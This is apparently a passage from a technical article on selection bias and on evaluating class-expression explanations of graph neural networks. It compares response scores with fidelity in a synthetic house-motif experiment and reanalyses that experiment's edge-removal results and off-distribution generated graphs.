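*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. In its example, which the article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and each has an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

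Picking the highest-scoring candidate overestimates its score, and the overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Among 10,000 equally good expressions, the highest estimate averages about 3.85 standard errors above the true value. If each mean logit has a standard error of 0.2, the chosen expression would appear about 0.77 better than it is. That is more than the penalty for an extra class name, so the search could keep a useless part by chance.

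Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. If the true scores and the independent errors are both normally distributed, the expected genuine fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is that of the errors. If s and e are both 0.2, half the lead is expected to be genuine. Using 400 graphs per expression instead of 100 would halve e and raise the fraction to 80%.

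Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Those loops differ from the beam search in many ways, but both choose by a noisy score and then report the same score, which causes the problem.

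Another weakness of the beam search is that it scores each mutated expression only once. An expression with a lucky batch in the third iteration therefore keeps its inflated score and stays in the beam until enough others overtake it. Generating new graphs for the surviving candidates in every iteration would prevent this but take about twice as much computation.

Each expression also needs its own graphs, since a graph built for one usually doesn't satisfy another. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared separate and shared test items for choosing among eight configurations of a language model. When 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro were split evenly, so that each configuration answered its own eight, the winner's reported accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy by 18.9 points.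 When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. Sharing gives each candidate more items and makes much of the luck common to all candidates, which cancels out when they are compared.

They also proved that when M candidates have independent errors, the bias is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of the summed error variances. For eight finalists with a standard error of 0.2 each, this limit is 0.37, while the average bias is 0.28 if the errors are normal and the finalists are equally good. For thousands of candidates, the limit is too loose to be useful.

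Choosing with one set of observations and evaluating with another avoids the bias of reporting the maximum. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) describes this approach, cross-validation, as the most common remedy. It usually requires dividing scarce data. Hu and Tang, for instance, set aside 64 tasks to evaluate the starting and current instructions. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points.

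A graph generator can produce as many new graphs as needed. After the search, one could take the 50 best expressions, generate 10,000 new graphs for each and use those graphs to choose again. This would take 500,000 runs of the model, 5% of the number used in the search. Another 10,000 graphs for the new winner would then give a mean with no selection bias and, if the logits have a standard deviation of 2, a standard error of 0.02.

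Scoring the chosen expression on new graphs corrects its score but does not ensure that it was the best choice. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that this kind of estimate tends to fall below the true value of the best option, because the first sample sometimes selects a worse one. New graphs from the same generator are also just as unlike real data as the old ones.

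### What a high score can support

A reader might take a high response score to mean that the model assigns the label to at least one graph that satisfies the expression, to most of the graphs the generator produces, or to every graph that satisfies the expression. These claims differ greatly in strength and need different evidence.

One example proves that some satisfying graph gets the label. If the label is a single yes-or-no output, a positive maximum provides that example. Picking the highest-scoring graph does not weaken the proof, because anyone can run the model on that graph again. But it misleads readers about how common such graphs are. In the table of three expressions, D₃ has a maximum of 9 but fails on most of its graphs.

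The share of positive outputs measures how often the model assigns the label to generated graphs. If the model assigns the label to all of 100 fresh graphs, we can be 95% confident that it does so for at least 97% of the graphs the generator produces for that expression. This confidence level would not hold for the 100 graphs used to select the expression during the search. A high mean output is weaker evidence that the model usually assigns the label, since D₃ has a mean of 3 but a share of only 0.4.

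The minimum is the relevant figure for the claim about every satisfying graph. One negative output refutes the claim, but it can't be proved by positive outputs, however many there are, because infinitely many graphs satisfy the expression and the generator may be unable to build the ones that fail. The toy model with mean aggregation shows this if its final constant is changed from −3 to −1. For A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C), the generator always builds the same row of three accounts, and the asset account's logit is 2 · 1 − 1 = 1. The mean, maximum and minimum are therefore all 1, and so is the share of positive outputs. If the asset account also pays three business accounts that pay nobody, it still satisfies the expression, but the mean over its neighbours falls to ¼ and its logit to 2 · ¼ − 1 = −0.5.

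Ruling out such cases requires an argument about the model itself. For example, *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) shows how to extract provably correct rules from models whose outputs can never fall when facts are added.

Even a proof of that kind would show only that the condition is sufficient for the label, not that it is necessary. No way of combining the outputs shows necessity either, because the test never runs the model on a root node that fails the condition. For example, in the original toy model with sum aggregation, every graph generated from A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) ⊓ ∃t.(P ⊓ ∃t.C) gives the root a logit of 1. But an asset account that pays two business accounts with criminal contacts also gets a logit of 1, even though it fails the expression because it pays no personal account.

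A model that assigns the label to every node would give every expression a share of 1. Detecting this requires checking nodes for which the expression is false. Fidelity does this by comparing the expression with the model on all the nodes of a real test set.

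## The score compared with agreement on real data

Fidelity is the share of real test nodes on which an expression, used as a classifier, agrees with the model. The classifier assigns the label to every node that satisfies the expression and to no other node. For N test nodes,

fidelity = (number of nodes on which the expression and the model agree) / N

Calculating fidelity requires real data and the model's predictions on them, but no generated graphs or correct labels. Köhler and Heindorf used fidelity to check the expressions with the highest response scores. They also ran the same beam search with fidelity in place of the response score, and the two searches returned very different explanations of one model.

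### A rule that is never wrong and has a fidelity of 0.51

Suppose a model labels 500 of 1,000 nodes positive. An expression is true of 10 of those 500 and of no other node.

| | Expression true | Expression false |
|---|---|---|
| Model says positive | 10 | 490 |
| Model says negative | 0 | 500 |

The model labels all 10 nodes that satisfy the expression positive, but the expression's fidelity is only (10 + 500)/1,000 = 0.51. An expression that no node satisfies would get 0.50. Precision and recall measure separately what fidelity combines. Precision is the share of the nodes satisfying the expression that the model labels positive, here 10/10 = 1. Recall is the share of the model's positive nodes that satisfy the expression, here 10/500 = 0.02.

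The expression can still get a high response score because the 490 positive nodes it misses do not lower the score. Its condition can be sufficient for the label while covering only 2% of the cases in which the model assigns that label.

A fidelity near 0.5 can also mean something worse. When the model labels half of the nodes positive, and an expression is true of x positive and y negative nodes,

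fidelity = 0.5 + (x − y)/N

The example has x = 10 and y = 0, so its expression is reliable but few nodes satisfy it. An expression with x = 260 and y = 250 would have the same fidelity, 0.51, even though many more nodes satisfy it and they are almost as likely to be negative as positive.

The baseline of 0.5 holds only when the two labels are equally common. If the model labels 10 of 1,000 nodes positive, an expression that no node satisfies has a fidelity of 0.99. If the model labels every node positive, an expression's fidelity is the share of real nodes that satisfy it.

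### The house experiment

Köhler and Heindorf adapted BA-Shapes, a standard synthetic dataset for testing explanations. They grew a random graph of 10,000 nodes and attached 1,000 "houses" to it, each by a single edge. A house has an A-node at the top, two B-nodes in the middle and two C-nodes at the bottom. Its six edges run from the A-node to both B-nodes, between the B-nodes, from each B-node to the C-node below it, and between the C-nodes. Each node outside the houses has a 20% chance of being an A-node, 20% of being a B-node, 20% of being a C-node, and 40% of being a D-node, a type that doesn't occur in houses.

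The task is to tell which B-nodes belong to a house. Those that do are labelled 1 and the others 0, with about 2,000 of each. A two-layer GraphSAGE model trained on one such graph of 15,000 nodes reached a test accuracy of 0.97. The search that maximised fidelity used a second graph, and the fidelity of the final expressions was measured on a third, so selection did not inflate the reported fidelities.

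The table gives the three best expressions from each search, followed by three correct descriptions of a house that Köhler and Heindorf wrote for comparison. The last column is the model's highest output over the generated graphs.

| Expression | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best by output, first | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12.52 |
| Best by output, second | 0.50 | 0.63 | 12.39 |
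| Best by output, third | 0.51 | 0.63 | 11.89 |
| Best by fidelity, first | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Best by fidelity, second | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Best by fidelity, third | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| House, shortest description | 0.93 | 1.00 | −1.91 |
| House, one restriction per edge | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| House, everything two layers can reach | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.35 |

These fidelities must count only B-nodes. Every expression begins with B, so it is false for the other 11,000 nodes in the graph. If the model never labels those nodes positive, including them would raise every fidelity to at least 0.73.

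Without its redundant parts, the second expression by output is

B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.B ⊓ ∃to.C ⊓ ∃to.(D ⊓ ∃to.B ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.A))

The printed version also contains ∃to.D and repeats ∃to.B and ∃to.C. It describes a B-node with neighbours of all four types. The D-neighbour has a B-neighbour and a C-neighbour, and that C-neighbour has an A-neighbour. The first three restrictions fit a house, but the last does not, because houses have no D-nodes and no edges between A-nodes and C-nodes.

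The best expression by fidelity is

B ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B) ⊓ ∃to.C) ⊓ ∃to.A

In words, the node is a B-node with an A-neighbour and a C-neighbour. The C-neighbour is next to another C-node and to a B-node that has a B-neighbour. Every B-node in a house meets these conditions.

### Explanation accuracy

Explanation accuracy compares an expression with the planted pattern and does not involve the model. To calculate it, one maps the expression's class names onto the nodes of the house, starting with the root and following the edges. An extra "abstract" node, connected to every node of the house, takes the class names that fit nowhere else. Then

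explanation accuracy = tp / (tp + fp + fn)

where tp is the number of house nodes that receive at least one class name, fn is the number that receive none, and fp is the number of class names on the abstract node. If several mappings are possible, the one with the highest accuracy counts.

For B ⊓ ∃to.A, two house nodes receive a class name and three do not, so the accuracy is 2/(2 + 0 + 3) = 0.4. For B ⊓ ∃to.(A ⊓ ∃to.C), the C must go to the abstract node because no house has an edge from A to C, and the accuracy falls to 2/(2 + 1 + 3) = 0.33.

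The second expression by output gets 0.63 in the same way. Its two D's and the A that follows a C go to the abstract node, and the remaining class names cover all five house nodes, which gives 5/(5 + 3 + 0) = 0.625. One of those five matches is generous, because the root B-node has an edge to only one of the two C-nodes, and the expression reaches the other through a D-node, which a house doesn't contain. That C still counts as a match because the abstract node is connected to everything.

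The same calculation reproduces the third expression's 0.63 but not the first's 0.45. As printed, the first expression has four class names that must go to the abstract node, so its accuracy should be 5/9, or 0.56. Six such names would give 5/11, or 0.45. The discrepancy matters because the edge-removal test used a graph from that expression.

### One expression, two opposite results

The shortest correct description of a house is B ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.C) ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.C. The model's predictions match this description on 93% of real B-nodes, but its highest output on graphs generated from the description is −1.91. If the model has a single logit for label 1, it assigned label 1 to none of these graphs.

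The three house descriptions suggest why. The shortest omits two of the house's six edges, and the generator adds only what an expression mentions. The second has one restriction for each edge, and its highest output is 1.67. The third describes the neighbours of a house B-node and their neighbours, which is about as far as a two-layer model can reach, and its highest output is 2.35. This is probably close to the model's output for an ordinary house. If so, the search by output found graphs with a logit about 10 points higher than a typical positive example, and it ranked correct descriptions of typical examples far below the expressions that produced those graphs.

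Cutting a pattern out of its surroundings changed predictions in another experiment too. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested methods that explain a prediction by a subgraph of the input. On the original BA-Shapes, which has no node types, they reran the model on the subgraph that GNNExplainer returned, and the predicted label changed in 19% of cases. For nodes at the top of a house, with the explanation cut to six edges, it changed in 66% of cases.

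The fidelities of 0.50 and 0.51 are hard to interpret without knowing how many nodes satisfy each expression, which Köhler and Heindorf do not report. The test graph has about 4,000 B-nodes, half of them positive, so a fidelity that rounds to 0.50 means that x and y differ by at most about 20 nodes. Either hardly any real node satisfies the expression, or the nodes that do are split almost evenly between the two labels. In both cases the expression is nearly useless for predicting the model's output on this data, but only in the second would it also fail as a sufficient condition there.

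Knowing the model's average logit on the real nodes that satisfy each expression would also help. If it were near 12 for the winning expressions, the generated graphs would fairly represent how the model treats such nodes, but if it were near 0, the high score would come from the way the generator builds graphs.

The experiment covers only one synthetic dataset and one architecture, and each search contributes three expressions that are close variants of one another. Köhler and Heindorf give a standard deviation for the model's accuracy, which suggests that they trained it more than once, but they report explanations for only one model and no repeated searches. Chance in the choice of test nodes cannot explain the gap between 0.50 and 0.97, since the standard error of a fidelity measured on 4,000 independent nodes is at most 0.008. It is unknown how much the gap would vary between trained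 models.

### Do the edge removals reveal a spurious correlation?

Köhler and Heindorf took the graph with the highest output, 12.52, and deleted all edges of one type at a time.

| Edges removed | Found in houses? | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–D | no | 5.87 | 6.65 |
| A–B | yes | 7.75 | 4.77 |
| B–B | yes | 8.08 | 4.44 |
| B–C | yes | 9.91 | 2.61 |
| A–D | no | 10.97 | 1.55 |
| A–C | no | 11.67 | 0.85 |
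| D–D | no | 12.12 | 0.40 |
| C–D | no | 12.28 | 0.24 |
| A–A | no | 12.52 | 0 |
| C–C | yes | 12.52 | 0 |

They expected the output to fall when they removed house edges and to rise when they removed other edges. Instead, removing B–D edges, which no house contains, caused the largest drop, and removing C–C edges, which every house contains, did not change the output. They concluded that the model had learned spurious correlations, meaning it relies on features that accompany the label in the training data without determining it. They also cite an earlier finding of such correlations in motif datasets without node types.

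That conclusion holds only if the model's output depends on B–D edges, those edges occur with label 1 in the training data, and the model uses them when it classifies real nodes.

The table supports the first, at least for this graph, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests because the removals are not comparable. Köhler and Heindorf do not say how many edges of each type the graph had, but in the printed expression the root has more restrictions leading to D-nodes than to nodes of any other type. Deleting the B–D edges also cuts the root off from the branch beyond one of the D-nodes, so the drop includes any effect of losing that branch.

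An edge's position relative to the root explains the order of the rows better than whether it belongs to a house. The four largest drops are for the four edge types that involve a B-node, and the root is a B-node. The other edges connect to the root only through another node, and none of them changes the output by more than 1.55. C–C is the only house edge type without a B-node. The graph may also have had no C–C edges, since the printed expression has none to build, in which case removing them would not have changed the output.

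The printed expression has no A–D or D–D edges either, yet removing those edges lowered the output by 1.55 and 0.40 respectively. The published procedure cannot build them from that expression. Together with the accuracy of 0.45, this suggests that the first expression contains a misprint or that the program differed from the pseudocode.

It is also unsurprising that no removal raised the output, because the search had selected the expression for its high output, and the graph in the table had the highest output of those built from it. Most parts of such a graph will contribute to its output, whatever the reason. Removing parts from a graph not selected for its output would be a fairer test.

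A count shows that the second requirement fails. A B-node in a house can have a D-neighbour only through the single edge that attaches the house to the rest of the graph. At most one of the house's two B-nodes has that edge, and it leads to a D-node 40% of the time, so at most about 400 of the 2,000 house B-nodes have a D-neighbour. A B-node outside the houses has at least three neighbours in the random graph, each with a 40% chance of being a D-node. Its chance of having no D-neighbour is at most 0.6³ = 0.22, so at least 1,560 of the 2,000 B-nodes outside the houses have a D-neighbour.

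In the training data, a D-neighbour is evidence for label 0, because about four in five or more of the B-nodes that have one lie outside the houses. A model that had learned this correlation would lower its output when a D-node appears next to the root, but the model in the experiment raised its output. It might still have learned a subtler correlation with some combination of neighbours, but removing one edge type at a time from one graph cannot reveal that.

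At an accuracy of 0.97, the model mislabels about 120 of 4,000 real B-nodes. Even if all of these errors fell on B-nodes that have a D-neighbour and lie outside the houses, the model would still correctly label more than 90% of such nodes as negative. So B–D edges do not normally trigger the positive label in real data, whatever their effect in the generated graph.

Extrapolation fits the evidence better. The winning graph combines features that rarely occur together in training, and nothing in training limits how high the output can go on such a graph. Köhler and Heindorf come close to this view when they write that maximising the output "identifies outliers" and recommend the method for finding peaks outside the training data. A direct test would add a D-neighbour to real house B-nodes, remove one from real B-nodes elsewhere, and record how often the prediction changes.

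### What a fidelity of 0.97 leaves open

Köhler and Heindorf also conclude that the expressions chosen by fidelity explain the model correctly, because they match the house. The match supports this less than it seems to. Let a be the model's accuracy and b the accuracy of an expression as a classifier of the true labels. The two can disagree only on nodes where at least one of them is wrong, so

fidelity ≥ a + b − 1

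An expression that identified every house node perfectly would have b = 1 and a fidelity of exactly 0.97, regardless of how the model reached its predictions. For an accurate model, any accurate description of the data has high fidelity. Fidelity measures how well a condition predicts the model's labels on data like the test set, but the model may compute those labels quite differently from the condition.

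The planted pattern is not a safe standard for that computation either. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth in its decision. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this on the original BA-Shapes with a three-layer model. They ran the model on various parts of the graph around nodes in the middle of a house (the B-nodes here). The model nearly always predicted correctly from the whole house, but it also did so from only the triangle at the top or only the square at the bottom. They recommend trying several candidate patterns on the trained model and using the best one as the standard, instead of assuming that the model needs the whole house.

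On real data nobody can separate the triangle from the square, because every house contains both. Class expressions have the same problem. If every business account in the data pays a criminal account, then A ⊓ ∃t.B and A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) are true of the same real accounts and have the same fidelity for any model. Generated graphs separate them. The toy model with sum aggregation gives a logit of −3 for the first expression and −1 for the second.

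Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHTRAIL*, point out that two different subgraphs can produce the same computation trees, the trees of messages that a GNN processes. The model's outputs are then identical for both subgraphs, so replacing one with the other in a formula leaves its fidelity unchanged, and more data would not help tell them apart.

Fidelity also misses how the model behaves on cases that don't occur in the data. The toy model with sum aggregation wrongly flags an asset account that pays a single business account with three criminal contacts. If no such account occurs in the test data, this error cannot lower the fidelity of the exact fraud rule. The best argument for the response score is that a generator might build graphs that reveal such errors.

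Finally, calculating fidelity requires a sample of real graphs, so someone who has access to a model but not to data like its training data cannot do it. If the population changes after testing, for example because fraudsters start using longer chains of accounts, the old figure no longer measures how well the expression predicts the model.

### Other explainers that fit logic to predictions

Several other methods search for a logical formula that reproduces a model's predictions on data. They define fidelity differently, so their figures are not always comparable.

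*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) uses the program DL-Learner to find class expressions that separate the molecules a GNN labels mutagenic from the rest. It defines fidelity as the share of the atoms or bonds a rule refers to that GNNExplainer also marks as important. The rule "has a phosphorus atom", for non-mutagenic molecules, had a fidelity of 100% but applied in only 4% of cases, so its agreement with the GNN could be at most 0.54 if the two labels were equally common.

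*EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared two methods that learn class expressions with two that return subgraphs. It calls agreement with the model "explanation accuracy", which is a different quantity from the one in the house experiment. On a dataset of British rock units, the class-expression learner EvoLearner had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.44, and it agreed with the model on 54% of nodes. The subgraph method PGExplainer agreed on 70%, but its recall was only 0.57. On a dataset of molecules, EvoLearner learned its expressions from the model's predictions, but they agreed with the true labels slightly more often than with the model, 72% against 69%.

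GLGExplainer collects subgraphs from a local explainer, groups similar ones into clusters, and builds Boolean formulas about whole graphs from the clusters. When Armgaan and colleagues ran it on Mutagenicity, another dataset of molecules, its formulas agreed with the model on 62% of test graphs. Agreement fell to 53% when they replaced each cluster with one representative subgraph, which is necessary for a person to read the formula. Their own method, GraphTrail, builds formulas from computation trees and reached 72% agreement.

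A class expression avoids the gap between 62% and 53%, because the test evaluates the same formula that a person reads. The gap can be extreme for formulas about subgraphs. In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaluated such formulas in the form that users see. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules with two classes, GraphTrail scored exactly 50% even though none of its subgraphs was chemically valid. No molecule could match them, so every molecule in one class counted as correctly explained and none in the other did. GraphTrail's formulas therefore behaved like the expression that is true of nothing, which also has a fidelity of 0.50. LogicXGNN, which takes its patterns from the neighbourhoods of real nodes, scored 85%.

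Geng and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of a class that a method still classifies correctly after they discard the method's invalid subgraphs. GraphTrail's coverage on BBBP was zero for both classes. Reporting the number of real nodes that satisfy each class expression would serve the same purpose in the house experiment.

All these methods compare labels. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) also compares logits. Its method, TreeX, keeps the trained GNN but changes how the graph vector is built. Instead of combining node vectors, TreeX adds up a weighted vector for each logical rule that the graph satisfies, then passes the sum to the model's original classifier. On BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset of planted patterns, TreeX predicted the same label as the model for 89% of test graphs, but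 its logits differed from the model's by 3.3 on average. A formula can thus agree with most of a model's decisions on real graphs and still poorly predict the outputs that the response score measures.

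## Why graphs unlike the training data can mislead

The response score and fidelity can disagree because they run the model on different populations of graphs. The data distribution is the population from which the model's training and test data come. For a class expression D, let P be the distribution of real nodes that satisfy D, each with the graph around it, and let Q be the distribution of root nodes that the generator produces for D. A mean response score estimates the model's average logit under Q. Someone who wants to know how the model treats real nodes needs the average under P, and the score misses it by

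gap(D) = average logit under Q − average logit under P

If we use probabilities instead of logits, the gap is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input can come from both. Logits are unbounded, so the gap can be any size even when the distance is small.

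### How generated graphs depart from the data

An input is off-distribution if the data distribution would produce it rarely or never. For a GNN, only differences that can affect its output matter. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes such differences with d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its type. Its 1-pattern adds the number of neighbours of each type, and its 2-pattern adds the 1-patterns of those neighbours. A GNN with d layers and no global readout computes the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. A generated graph of five nodes can therefore replace a real graph of 15,000 nodes without changing the GNN's output at the root, provided that the root's d-pattern occurs in the data.

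A generated graph often does not resemble the training data. Its root may have too few neighbours, as with B ⊓ ∃to.A, or, if the expression repeats a part, more neighbours of one type than any real node has. Each branch also stops where the expression stops, so even a root with a normal number of neighbours may have unusual neighbours, which a two-layer model can detect.

Generated graphs can also combine types in ways the training data doesn't. The beam search adds types at random, so in a payment network where business accounts never pay asset accounts, it can still produce A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.A), in which a business account pays an asset account. If a generator chose numerical features independently, such as an account's age and the length of its payment history, it could produce a two-day-old account with 30 years of transactions.

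The total size of the graph matters less for models that classify nodes than for models that make predictions about whole graphs. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained models on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Most models' performance fell by only about 2% when the task was to find the community a node belongs to. GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours, did well at counting the triangles in a whole graph at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs.

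Most research on graph size examines whether models trained on small graphs work on large ones. Here, the model was trained on large graphs and the generator gives it small ones, which may be harder. In *Going with the Flow* (2025), GNNs estimated Banzhaf values, which measure each player's influence in a cooperative game. GNNs trained on small graphs and tested on large ones did much better than GNNs trained on large graphs and tested on small ones.

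### Six neighbours that no real node has

An invented model shows how a search can exploit these differences. It classifies B-nodes by

logit = −3 + 2 × (number of C-neighbours) + (number of A-neighbours)

In the model's training data, no B-node has more than two C-neighbours or more than one A-neighbour, so the logits of real nodes range from −3 to 2. The table gives the highest logit that the generator can produce for each of three expressions, and that logit minus the penalty of 0.5 per class name. These values hold if the model counts neighbouring nodes rather than edges.

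| Expression | Highest logit | After penalty |
|---|---|---|
| B ⊓ ∃r.C | −3 + 2 = −1 | −2 |
| B ⊓ ∃r.C ⊓ ∃r.A | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 | −1.5 |
| B with ∃r.C six times | −3 + 12 = 9 | 5.5 |

The third expression wins easily, even though no real node resembles the graph that produced its score. The generator creates a new node for each repeat of ∃r.C half the time, so all six C-neighbours are distinct in 1 graph out of 32, and a batch of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one such graph. Using the mean reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The average root has 3.5 C-neighbours and a logit of 4, or 0.5 after the penalty, which is still higher than −1.5.

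The penalty cannot stop the growth, because each further ∃r.C raises the highest logit by up to 2 and the average by 1 but increases the penalty by only 0.5. Yet all these expressions are logically equivalent to B ⊓ ∃r.C, the lowest-scoring expression in the table. A reader who took the highest-scoring expression literally would expect the model to label any B-node with a C-neighbour positive, but a real B-node with a single C-neighbour and no A-neighbour has a logit of −1.

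Nobody could have predicted the logit of 9 from real data. Suppose a second model counts at most two C-neighbours. It agrees with the first on every real node, so any expression has the same fidelity for both. But for a root with six C-neighbours, the second model's logit is −3 + 4 = 1 instead of 9. The training data do not determine which of the two models training will produce.

The same unlimited growth can occur in other GNNs built from ReLUs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line its output eventually changes at a constant rate. In a one-layer GNN with sum aggregation, each extra copy of a neighbour adds the same vector to the aggregate. After enough copies, each further copy therefore changes the logit by the same amount. Unless that amount is zero, the logit rises or falls without limit as copies are added.

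### Scores that are too low

A correct short explanation can instead score too low. Suppose that nine in ten real B-nodes with both a C-neighbour and an A-neighbour also have a second C-neighbour. The first model gives the nodes with a second C-neighbour a logit of 2 and the others a logit of 0, for an average of 1.8. It labels 90% of all these B-nodes positive, so B ⊓ ∃r.C ⊓ ∃r.A is a good explanation of its behaviour on real data. But the generator never adds the second C-neighbour, because the expression doesn't include it, so the score before the penalty is 0. The same effect may explain the low output for the shortest correct description of a house.

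Missing surroundings can also raise a score. If a model subtracted 1 from a node's logit for each D-neighbour, and real B-nodes had two on average, the logits for any expression that didn't mention D would be about 2 points too high, because its generated graphs would leave those neighbours out. The ranking would not change if this error were equal for all expressions, but real nodes that satisfy one expression may have more D-neighbours than those that satisfy another.

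### What changes with mean aggregation

A model that averages over neighbours responds to shares instead of counts. Take

logit = −3 + 8 × (share of C-neighbours) + 4 × (share of A-neighbours)

This logit is at most 5 for any graph. Repeating ∃r.C does not raise it, because one C-neighbour and six C-neighbours both make up 100% of the neighbours. With the penalty, the six-part expression's score falls to 1.5.

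Averaging shifts the problem to short expressions. The root built from B ⊓ ∃r.C has a single neighbour, so its share of C-neighbours is 1, its logit is 5 and its score after the penalty is 4. If every real B-node has six neighbours, again with at most two of type C and one of type A, real nodes with at least one C-neighbour have logits between −1.67 and 0.33. Averaging therefore limits the effect of repetition but makes missing neighbours matter more, because each neighbour the generator leaves out increases the weight of those it includes.

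Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, analyse this effect for tests that remove edges from real graphs. An edge can be removed by deleting it, so that the model recomputes its averages, or by setting the message along it to zero, which leaves the denominator unchanged. The two operations give identical outputs under plain sum aggregation but can differ under mean aggregation. In the example, suppose a real node has two C-neighbours, one A-neighbour and three others, and the test keeps only one C and the A. Deleting the other edges gives a logit of −3 + 4 + 2 = 3, while setting their messages to zero gives −3 + 8/6 + 4/6 = −1. The generator's small graphs correspond to deletion.

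The choice of operation also affects comparisons between explanations. Di Mauro and colleagues used each operation to build a ranking of edges, then evaluated both rankings under both operations by measuring how far the logit fell as they removed the top-ranked edges. They tested GCN and GATv2, two kinds of GNN that weight messages by the structure of the graph. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it. As a control, they ran the test on GIN, where the theory predicts no difference, and the outputs agreed to within 0.00001.

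Köhler and Heindorf's paper does not give enough detail to tell which of the two invented models is closer to the one in the house experiment. They trained a separate GraphSAGE layer for each combination of source type, edge type and target type, but did not name the aggregation function, so only their code can settle the question. The name GraphSAGE doesn't identify the function, since Di Mauro and colleagues tested versions with sums and with means. Debian's *hetero_conv_dblp.py*, an example program for the GNN library PyTorch Geometric, has a similar design, with one GraphSAGE layer per edge type, and uses the library's default aggregation, the mean.

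If Köhler and Heindorf also used the mean, the number of neighbours alone cannot explain the output of 12.52. Every node started with the same feature, 1, so the first layer's mean over a node's C-neighbours would be 1 if it had any and 0 if it had none. After that layer, the model could distinguish only 16 kinds of B-node, according to which of the four types occurred among their neighbours. Extra neighbours could still change the averages in the second layer. The high output would then come from unusual mixtures of neighbours, such as mixtures that include nodes at the ends of branches, which lack most of the connections a real node has. If the model used sums, the number of neighbours could also have contributed.

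### How GNNs behave away from their training data

Invented models can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Yehudai and colleagues proved a general version of the point about the two models that agree on all real nodes. For any finite set of d-patterns, and any outputs assigned independently to them, there is a GNN with d + 2 layers that computes exactly those outputs. This applies when a d-layer GNN can solve the task and some set of patterns has a probability of less than 0.1% in the data but 95% among generated graphs. There is then a slightly deeper GNN that errs on less than 0.1% of real nodes and on at least 95% of generated ones.

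The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Yehudai and colleagues used a GNN with random weights to label random graphs, then trained a second GNN to reproduce the labels, so a perfect solution was available. Training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each possible edge was present with a probability of 0.3. Local patterns affected the error more than graph size did. The error grew on larger graphs with the same edge probability, where nodes have more neighbours. The model did much better on larger graphs when the edge probability was lowered to keep the average number of neighbours constant. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives about as many neighbours as in training.

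They also trained models on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. In five datasets, accuracy was 7.3 to 15.5 percentage points lower on the large graphs than on the small ones, but in the other two it was 0.6 and 5.2 points higher. The total variation distance between the patterns of small and large graphs did not predict well how much accuracy fell. The distance was 0.16 for NCI1, a dataset of molecules, where accuracy fell by 9.6 points, and 0.48 for a dataset of proteins, where accuracy did not fall. A measured distance can therefore be a sign that outputs may be unreliable, but it does not measure how unreliable they are.

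*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) found that a GNN's activations and the lengths of its internal vectors shrink as the distribution shift grows. The house experiment can still produce very high outputs because a search for high outputs looks for exceptions to this general tendency. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives a factor κ that falls below 1 when a shift makes a model overconfident, and corrects the logits by multiplying them by κ. With κ = 0.5, a logit of 4 would become 2, and the probability would drop from 0.98 to 0.88. Estimating such a correction from examples requires true labels, which generated graphs do not have.

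### Measuring and correcting the shift

Explanations of single predictions raise the same problem, because researchers usually test them by removing edges and running the model again. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) illustrate this in *GInX-Eval* with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. When they gave a model only the fragments that explain why certain molecules are toxic, it classified the fragments as non-toxic, and its internal vectors for them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

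To detect the shift, Amara and colleagues deliberately deleted edges in the wrong order, starting with those outside the known correct explanation. These edges carry no information about the label, so deleting them should not change accuracy. But accuracy fell on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset whose graphs contain either houses or grids.

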